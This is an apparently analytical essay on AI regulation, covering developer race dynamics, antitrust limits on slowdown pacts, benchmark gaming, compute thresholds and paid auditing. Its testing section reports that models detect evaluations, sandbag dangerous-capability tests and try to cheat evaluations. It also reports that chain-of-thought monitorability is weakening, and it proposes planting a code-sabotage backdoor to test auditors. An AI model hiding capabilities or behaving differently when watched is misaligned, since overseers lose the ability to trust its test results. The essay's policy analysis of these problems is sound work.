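A strict law that covers only one firm has a different effect. Suppose A faces the penalty of 2.5 and B, which is based abroad, does not. B stays fast. A now earns 1 by being careful and 0.5 by being fast, so it becomes careful. But its profit has fallen from 3 to 1, while B's has risen from 3 to 8. A will probably lobby against the law or think about moving. The table doesn't show whether the public is safer, because that depends on how much of the danger comes from the less careful firm.

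Firms can sometimes escape the dilemma without a regulator if they face it every year. Each can be careful as long as its rival is, and threaten to race forever if the rival cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so being careful is at least as profitable if the firm values next year's profit at 40% or more of this year's. But each firm must be able to see whether the other has been careful. The threat also does little to deter a firm that expects one competitor to win the race outright next year, because that firm will place very little value on later profits.

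### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

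Unlike the firms in the previous game, teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

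s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ set to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer because the outcome depends more on skill, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

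Knowing rivals' capabilities can make disaster more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Legislatures that require developers to publish how capable their models are should consider that disclosure could have this effect, and so should companies that volunteer the information, as OpenAI did with its record of pretraining loss. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

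The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. In the race between two ignorant teams with a 50% chance of disaster, a law holding both to a safety level of 0.9 would still leave each with an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster would fall to 10%. If the law covered only one team, the other's best choice would be a safety level of about 0.75, and the chance of disaster would be about 20%.

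A one-sided law works much better here than in the two-firm game. The unregulated team becomes more careful because it has a head start and no longer needs to take such large risks to win. The regulated team wins only about 36% of the time and will still object. The results differ because an unregulated firm in the first game gains the same amount from speed whatever its rival does. With several unregulated teams, the benefit would be smaller because they would still race each other.

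These percentages are not forecasts, because real developers release many models, learn about one another's progress along the way, and can recover from most failures. The useful result is that the effect of a local law depends heavily on whether unregulated rivals relax once they are ahead, which researchers could study.

### Which rules the argument defeats

Some rules change incentives, so the claim that rules leave them untouched is too broad. A penalty that makes rushing unprofitable, for example, is both a rule and an incentive. Karpf (2026) makes the same point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he writes that regulations "shape market incentives and social behaviors".

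The economics does support a narrower objection. A rule with a small expected penalty will not stop a developer from rushing, and a rule whose compliance officials can't verify will mostly produce paperwork. A rule that covers only some competitors may shift business to the others, although the race model gives some reason to hope that it would still reduce the danger. In principle, legislators can fix these faults with larger penalties, better inspection and wider coverage. Wider coverage is probably the hardest because it requires governments to agree with one another.

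Experts seem to think competition is dangerous but manageable. The 272 who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe of 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition over five years at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%, while five other risks, including dangerous capabilities, stayed above 10%. These figures are averages of personal judgements about loosely defined scenarios.

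### May rivals agree to slow down?

Developers could also try to leave the race by agreeing among themselves. In the two-firm game, a binding promise to be careful would raise each firm's profit from 3 to 6, just as a law would. But an agreement to raise prices could have the same payoffs. Both kinds of agreement benefit the firms by limiting competition, so higher profits alone don't show whether an agreement is a safety pact or a cartel.

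This became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He had since concluded that investing in prevention was not enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. He thought the US government would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver to allow certain safety conversations between companies.

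The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI responded favourably. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They rely on the executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating,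 and OpenAI's decision to proceed as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But a developer that slows down alone gets the least attractive outcome in the table, earning 1 while its fast rival earns 8. The complaint quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Still, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has a good point that under a private agreement the companies would decide how careful to be, and the public would have no way to hold them to it.

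Officials in Washington were suspicious too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which would go much further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

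The two requests are consistent, because a firm stuck in the race would gain from either a law or a pact. But they don't prove good faith, since a would-be cartel would like a pact just as much. Karpf notes that Anthropic leads the race and was not worried enough to delay its public offering. A leader has more to gain than its challengers from an agreement that fixes everyone's pace.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether the companies needed an exemption. Most thought they did not, and the most common answer was that the agencies should issue guidance instead. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Evan Miller,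 an antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing ways to do it.

An agreement to slow down, unlike one to share test methods, faces a real antitrust obstacle. One of the Chamber's respondents cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The respondent thought the ruling might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. If so, a pact could be illegal even if it prevented a disaster. Another respondent concluded that governments should regulate frontier AI in advance, because the major developers' own incentives would not keep it safe.

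Amodei has since moved in that direction, proposing principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and pacing the frontier. The subscribers' suit would not obstruct such a statute, since the subscribers accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation. However, developers outside US jurisdiction would still be free to race.

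## Do output limits and tests still work once developers optimise for them?

A penalty deters a developer only if officials can detect violations. For an output rule, they usually have to test the system, and companies that gain by passing a test will learn to pass it. Tests stay most reliable under this pressure when the harm is easy to see and the product can't behave differently for an inspector, but AI benchmarks seldom meet both conditions.

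### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests for its diesel cars. Because laboratory tests follow a standard routine, Volkswagen's engineers could write software that detected a test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco cite the case in their essay in Issues in Science and Technology as an example of a company adapting to the measurement instead of the purpose behind it.

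The emissions rule was in most respects a good output rule. It set a numerical limit on pollutants that instruments could measure accurately. Its weakness was that officials tested cars in conditions that the cars' software could detect. Researchers from West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where there was no test for the software to detect.

Crash tests are harder to cheat than diesel emissions tests because software can't thicken a car's steel just for the test. An AI model is more like the diesel engine, since it can respond differently to examiners and customers.

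### Why a benchmark is not a crash test

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) object for a different reason to the comparison with crash tests, which they think underlies the EU AI Act and other plans to test models before release. Engineers know how speed and construction affect a crash, so they can expect a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h to protect them at 60 too. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a safe answer to one question guarantees little about the answer to the next, or even to the same question in slightly different words.

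They demonstrated this with AIR-Bench, a benchmark of 5,694 dangerous requests on which a model scores well by refusing. They took ten requests from each of 16 categories, wrote 20 versions of each that differed only in the formatting and wording of the instructions around the request, and gave them to 11 models. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst versions. For Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20. On 160 requests, those gaps amount to 8 and 32 answers. A gap of 8 could partly be chance, but a gap of 32 is hard to dismiss as chance.

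The models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. As a partial remedy, evaluators could word each question in many ways, as Stanovsky and colleagues did, and a cautious regulator could judge each model by its worst score.

Their broader claim, that benchmarks can't show a model to be safe until researchers understand how it reaches its decisions, goes too far. Regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show how often they help and harm. Testing a chatbot on a large random sample of real requests could similarly show roughly how often it gives dangerous answers. That estimate becomes unreliable if people use the chatbot differently after its release or search for ways around its safeguards, and some certainly will.

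A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a model gives dangerous instructions during a test, officials know that it can, but a model that refuses might still give them if asked differently. Officials therefore have better grounds for stopping a release when a model fails a benchmark than for certifying the model as safe when it passes.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead regulate AI according to its use. For high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, driving and legal decisions, a person would have to supervise the system, and auditors would examine its outputs in real use. For lower-risk uses, such as summarising text or generating images, companies would have to warn users, much as American law requires labels on some hazardous substances.

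The proposal for high-risk uses is sensible where supervision works. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that experts may gradually come to approve whatever the machine suggests, and they want research on keeping reviewers engaged. The proposal is harder to apply to self-driving cars, because their main attraction is that nobody has to watch the road.

The proposal for lower-risk uses has a worse problem, because warning users does little about externalities, the harms that fall on other people. When someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate, the classmate never sees the warning. A general-purpose chatbot is also hard to classify, because it may summarise a novel for one customer and diagnose a rash for the next.

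### Tests inside the system they measure

Gasser and colleagues would keep measuring but expect every measure to deteriorate. They argue that AI tests are part of the system they measure, because the competition that drives developers also affects how people design, use and publicise the tests. Once a benchmark matters commercially, its questions tend to end up in training data, and people learn less from a rising score.

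This can happen by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several benchmarks had got into the training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, describes a test of GPT-4 on easy programming problems from the website Codeforces. The model regularly solved problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later, probably because it had memorised the earlier answers. A separate study found that only nine of 30 models came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

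A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. Eriksson and colleagues describe a system that identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy because it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, have no drain.

Because Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, their review can't show how common such faults are. A more systematic study they cite examined 24 leading language model benchmarks and found that only four came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. These weaknesses have legal consequences because, under the EU AI Act, officials use benchmarks to judge the accuracy of high-risk systems and decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

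Gasser and colleagues think AI is especially prone to Goodhart's law because nobody has to plan the cheating. A school can teach to the test only if its teachers study the test and agree to do so, but training pushes a model towards whatever earns a reward. They overstate this when they write that models adapt during an evaluation, because developers normally keep a model's parameters fixed at that stage. Most adaptation happens between tests, when a developer trains the next version or picks the candidate with the best score, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. A law can still influence those decisions.

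### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that did so. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have caught some models detecting evaluations. This raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in ordinary use.

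A model can also hide its capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers asked leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a motive to encourage this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen models try to cheat in its evaluations. AISI treats the cases it detected as a minimum, because its detection system may have missed others. A setup mistake made one test impossible to solve, and a model tried so persistently to cheat on it that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

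If tests before release are unreliable, developers can watch models at work, often by having another model read their actions and written reasoning, but this is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AISI's monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

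OpenAI's researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But a company that sells models and a government institute that tests them reached much the same conclusion, and the company had little to gain by publishing it. A safety standard that depends on reading a model's reasoning could therefore weaken even if every developer complied in good faith.

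### What to do about a decaying measure

Gasser and colleagues propose "reflexive oversight", in which overseers regularly review their own tools. Suppose a regulator judges a social media platform by how much time users spend on it. The platform's AI may learn to show people political content that makes them angry. Gasser and colleagues favour periodic meetings over a better metric. At these meetings, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

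That would replace an output rule with a process rule. It is probably an improvement, but the group could comply on paper by meeting every quarter and approving everything. Gasser and colleagues' working example is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which companies state in advance how they will modify a device and validate the changes. The example fits only partly, because those plans mainly concern changes to the device, whereas reflexive oversight also requires officials to question the test.

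Gasser and colleagues recommend using several metrics that constrain one another. A chatbot could meet a strict limit on dangerous medical advice by refusing every medical question, but it would then score badly if the regulator also measured how often it answered harmless questions correctly. For hiring software, they suggest measuring predictive accuracy, selection rates across groups and stability when applicants come from different backgrounds. They would keep these scores separate because a single average can hide a serious failure.

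Using several metrics constrains a developer more than using one only if the developer can't raise them all in the same way. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study which found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise with models' general capability. Testing on ten of those benchmarks would be little better than testing on one, because a developer could improve on all of them just by building a more capable model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

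The essay's most original proposal is to learn from how metrics fail. Overseers would look for warning signs, such as a sudden run of near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, or benchmark scores that rise while results in real use do not improve. They would investigate why a measure had failed before replacing it. Every major test would also expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to.

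Expiry dates are a good idea because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an old test. Otherwise a test can last for years because neither the developer that scores well on it nor the organisation that sells it has a reason to abolish it. However, a law would have to specify what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. Keeping the old limit as a temporary minimum would be safer than having none. Gasser and colleagues admit that existing institutions can't yet do this kind of work. They suggest using several evaluators with different incentives, which raises the question of who pays them.

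### Hidden questions and road tests

Developers take longer to learn a test they can't see. Evaluators can withhold questions, change them often or test systems after release. Gasser and colleagues call secret and frequently updated tests necessary but think they treat only the symptom. Such tests may be more useful than that. Codeforces problems published after September 2021 immediately revealed GPT-4's weakness because it couldn't have memorised them. A regulator may not need a permanent solution if evaluators can replace questions faster than developers can learn them.

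Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a developer can keep retaking the test. Suppose the law allows one dangerous answer in a thousand and a chatbot gives two. The regulator asks 1,000 fresh questions in each test and passes any system with no more than one failure. The chatbot has a 41% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can try five times, it has a 93% chance of passing at least once.

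With 10,000 questions and a limit of ten failures, the chance of passing falls to about 1% on one attempt and 5% over five. But someone has to write and mark 10,000 new questions for each attempt. The regulator could also limit retakes, or require a developer to show what it changed before trying again.

Testing an AI model after release is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road. If Volkswagen's cars had cut their emissions whenever someone might have been measuring them, they would have had to cut them all the time. Similarly, a model that behaves well whenever a real conversation might be observed is safe in most of the ways that matter to its users.

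The methods for this monitoring are immature. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds: whether a system works, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law and how it affects society. Participants complained that they had no agreed standards and often didn't know what to measure. They also often lacked correct answers to compare a system's output with, since these may arrive late, cost too much or not exist at all.

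Participants also said that companies have little reason to report incidents, and that nobody will pay for monitoring unless customers want it. Public attention to incidents depends heavily on news coverage. Participants named Goodhart's law as a difficulty, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. These remarks are anonymous, so they can't show how common each problem is.

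Unlike laboratory tests, monitoring real use may involve reading people's private conversations. A regulator that wanted to know how often a chatbot gives bad advice about depression would have to weigh the value of knowing this against the privacy of the people who asked.

### Compute thresholds as a proxy

Some laws use a proxy for danger that doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, officials can compare it with computing records, and the model's behaviour during an inspection can't lower it.

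But danger depends on what a model can do, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023, the year the EU threshold dates from.

| Year | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
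|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The faster rate can hardly have lasted three years, because the final figure is probably less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Even at the slower rate, a developer could now match the 2023 model with one twenty-seventh of the compute, far below the threshold.

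The threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses after training, known as inference compute. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing laws and policies that use training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. In its example, a developer might need 10²⁶ operations to train a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ to train an equally capable model that uses more compute at inference. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation that keeps much of the large model's ability with less training compute.

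*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a broader measure, which has roughly this form:

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how much each kind of compute counts. If they are equal, ten times as much inference compute makes up for a tenth as much training compute. This combined measure would be a better proxy for capability but less convenient for officials, because customers may decide how much inference to buy long after the model's release.

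People also disagree about whether the EU threshold is too low or too high. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months. *The Closing Window*, by contrast, argues that a threshold meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models must fall as training becomes more efficient.

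Both sides may be right, because they want to use the number for different purposes. It has to rise as everyone trains larger models if it is meant to identify the few leading developers, but it has to fall if it is meant to identify models that could cause a catastrophe.

A leading developer is unlikely to train a worse model to avoid the extra duties, because capable models pay so well, but a smaller company near the threshold might. *Beyond Training* reports that researchers who favour thresholds accept that officials should combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. Officials then use the threshold mainly to decide where to look first, and have a chance to correct its mistakes.

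### Where the harm is easy to see

The EU's newest output rule has a much clearer target. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Earlier that year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

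This rule hardly needs a proxy, because the image itself is the harm. The victim can recognise it and a court can look at it. Behaving well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, would also be of little use to an app whose whole business is undressing people in photographs, because an inspector can pose as a customer and the app has to serve customers to make money.

General-purpose image generators are harder to deal with, so for them the ban borrows from process regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the ban, explains that the ban covers systems intended to make the prohibited material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make it and whose providers lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Such safeguards might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and acting on reports of misuse. To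 be adequate, they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from making the material or make that sufficiently unlikely.

One prohibited image from a general-purpose system therefore does not prove that its provider broke the law. Officials also have to assess the provider's precautions, which takes longer than checking an image and leaves more room for argument. But this standard should become stricter as safeguards improve, whereas a fixed maximum failure rate would stay the same until someone changed it.

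Labelling duties are easier to check. Providers of generative AI must mark their systems' output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, so an inspector can generate a picture and look for the mark. A grace period for systems on the EU market before August ended on 2 December, and Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

It is harder to ensure the public knows which material is artificial. Researchers quoted by Rao and colleagues warn that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text. A labelling law may therefore work badly for people who make fake evidence, even if it works well for companies that make ordinary advertisements.

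Even a clear rule about a visible harm needs someone to enforce it. The ban on intimate images took effect too recently for anyone to know how well it works. But according to The Brussels Times, 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

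## Can an audit be trusted when the audited company pays for it?

Governments that can't inspect an industry themselves often make its companies hire private auditors. The company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. Financial accounting and credit ratings work in much the same way. In the strongest experiment, such audits were badly misleading, but auditors reported far more honestly when someone else chose, paid and checked them. That reform is hard to apply to AI, mainly because nobody can measure a model's danger as reliably as an engineer can measure smoke.

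### Auditing factories in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat has some of India's most polluted rivers and industrial areas. Since 1996, its heavily polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

The rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. A factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

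Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

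The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system, which ran for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings without warning |
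| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depends on how well readings match the rechecks |

Under the accuracy scheme, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some factories in the usual system, without warning the auditors that they might. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

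Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. If readings followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average factory cleaner than about 58% of those in the usual system. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished them most severely. An honest report could lead to penalties as severe as cutting off a factory's electricity.

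With or without the reform, about 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly just for that day, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during tests.

### Why the four changes need one another

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

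They also argue that each change would have been weak alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no rechecks could keep the extra money and still take a bribe. Rechecks would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would still have a reason to make up the results.

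Legislators will be tempted to adopt only the cheapest parts of an audit reform, such as rules that AI developers use certified auditors and change them every few years. Gujarat already had both rules when 29% of its audits were false.

### What could an AI auditor measure?

Rechecks worked in Gujarat because the recheckers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. If an auditor's readings were consistently much lower than the recheckers', the auditor was probably at fault.

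An AI auditor might have to judge whether a model would help terrorists build a weapon. A second auditor who disagreed might have been more careful or just weighed the same evidence differently. If a government paid auditors for agreeing with each other, they would learn to write whatever a typical auditor writes.

Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model, or check the developer's records to see whether it ran a safety test when it claimed to. But if auditors earn bonuses only for the repeatable parts, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work predicts that they will neglect the rest.

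Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could adapt this by planting a fault in a copy of a model, such as a habit of sabotaging computer code whenever a certain phrase appears, and asking several auditors to examine the copy. Since the regulator would know the right answer, it could reward auditors for accuracy even without an agreed measure of danger. The test would give the regulator reason not to use auditors who miss every planted fault for important work, though auditors who find planted faults might still miss natural ones.

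Independent selection and central payment should be easier to copy. A government could charge developers a levy, use it to pay evaluators and decide who examines whom. The main obstacle is the industry's small size. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and hundreds of factories, so an auditor who annoyed one factory could still work for many others. An evaluator of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients and might hope to work for any of them later.

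### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year, publish the results and tell candidates about it.

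The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* explains the main measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. By convention, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination. Anyone with the same records can repeat the calculation, so this measure is more like a pollution reading than most AI tests are.

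However, few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

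City officials did little to resolve it. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

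The state comptroller's staff also did a recheck similar to the one in Gujarat. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA reports that the state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Even if several of those turn out not to be violations, the city missed a lot.

The city had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's notice, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Employers therefore had a reason to withhold an unflattering audit, since publishing it would give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim and the city was unlikely to contact an employer that published nothing.

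*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* notes that even when employers obtain an audit, the law does not require them to act on any disparity it finds. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, also objects that the audit statistics don't account for other differences between candidates, such as education. A low ratio might therefore reflect a difference in qualifications, and a high ratio might hide discrimination against a group whose members were better qualified.

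*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer who wanted a lenient audit could therefore find an auditor whose methods were lenient but legal, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to falsify readings to get the same result.

New York's experience is mainly evidence about enforcement, because too few employers published audits to show much about whether the auditors were honest. Enforcement may now be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a more aggressive commissioner and more money and staff. Inspectors could make a large difference just by asking employers that haven't published audits what software they use.

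### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier developers have gone further than New York's employers in one respect, by letting outsiders work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

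OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

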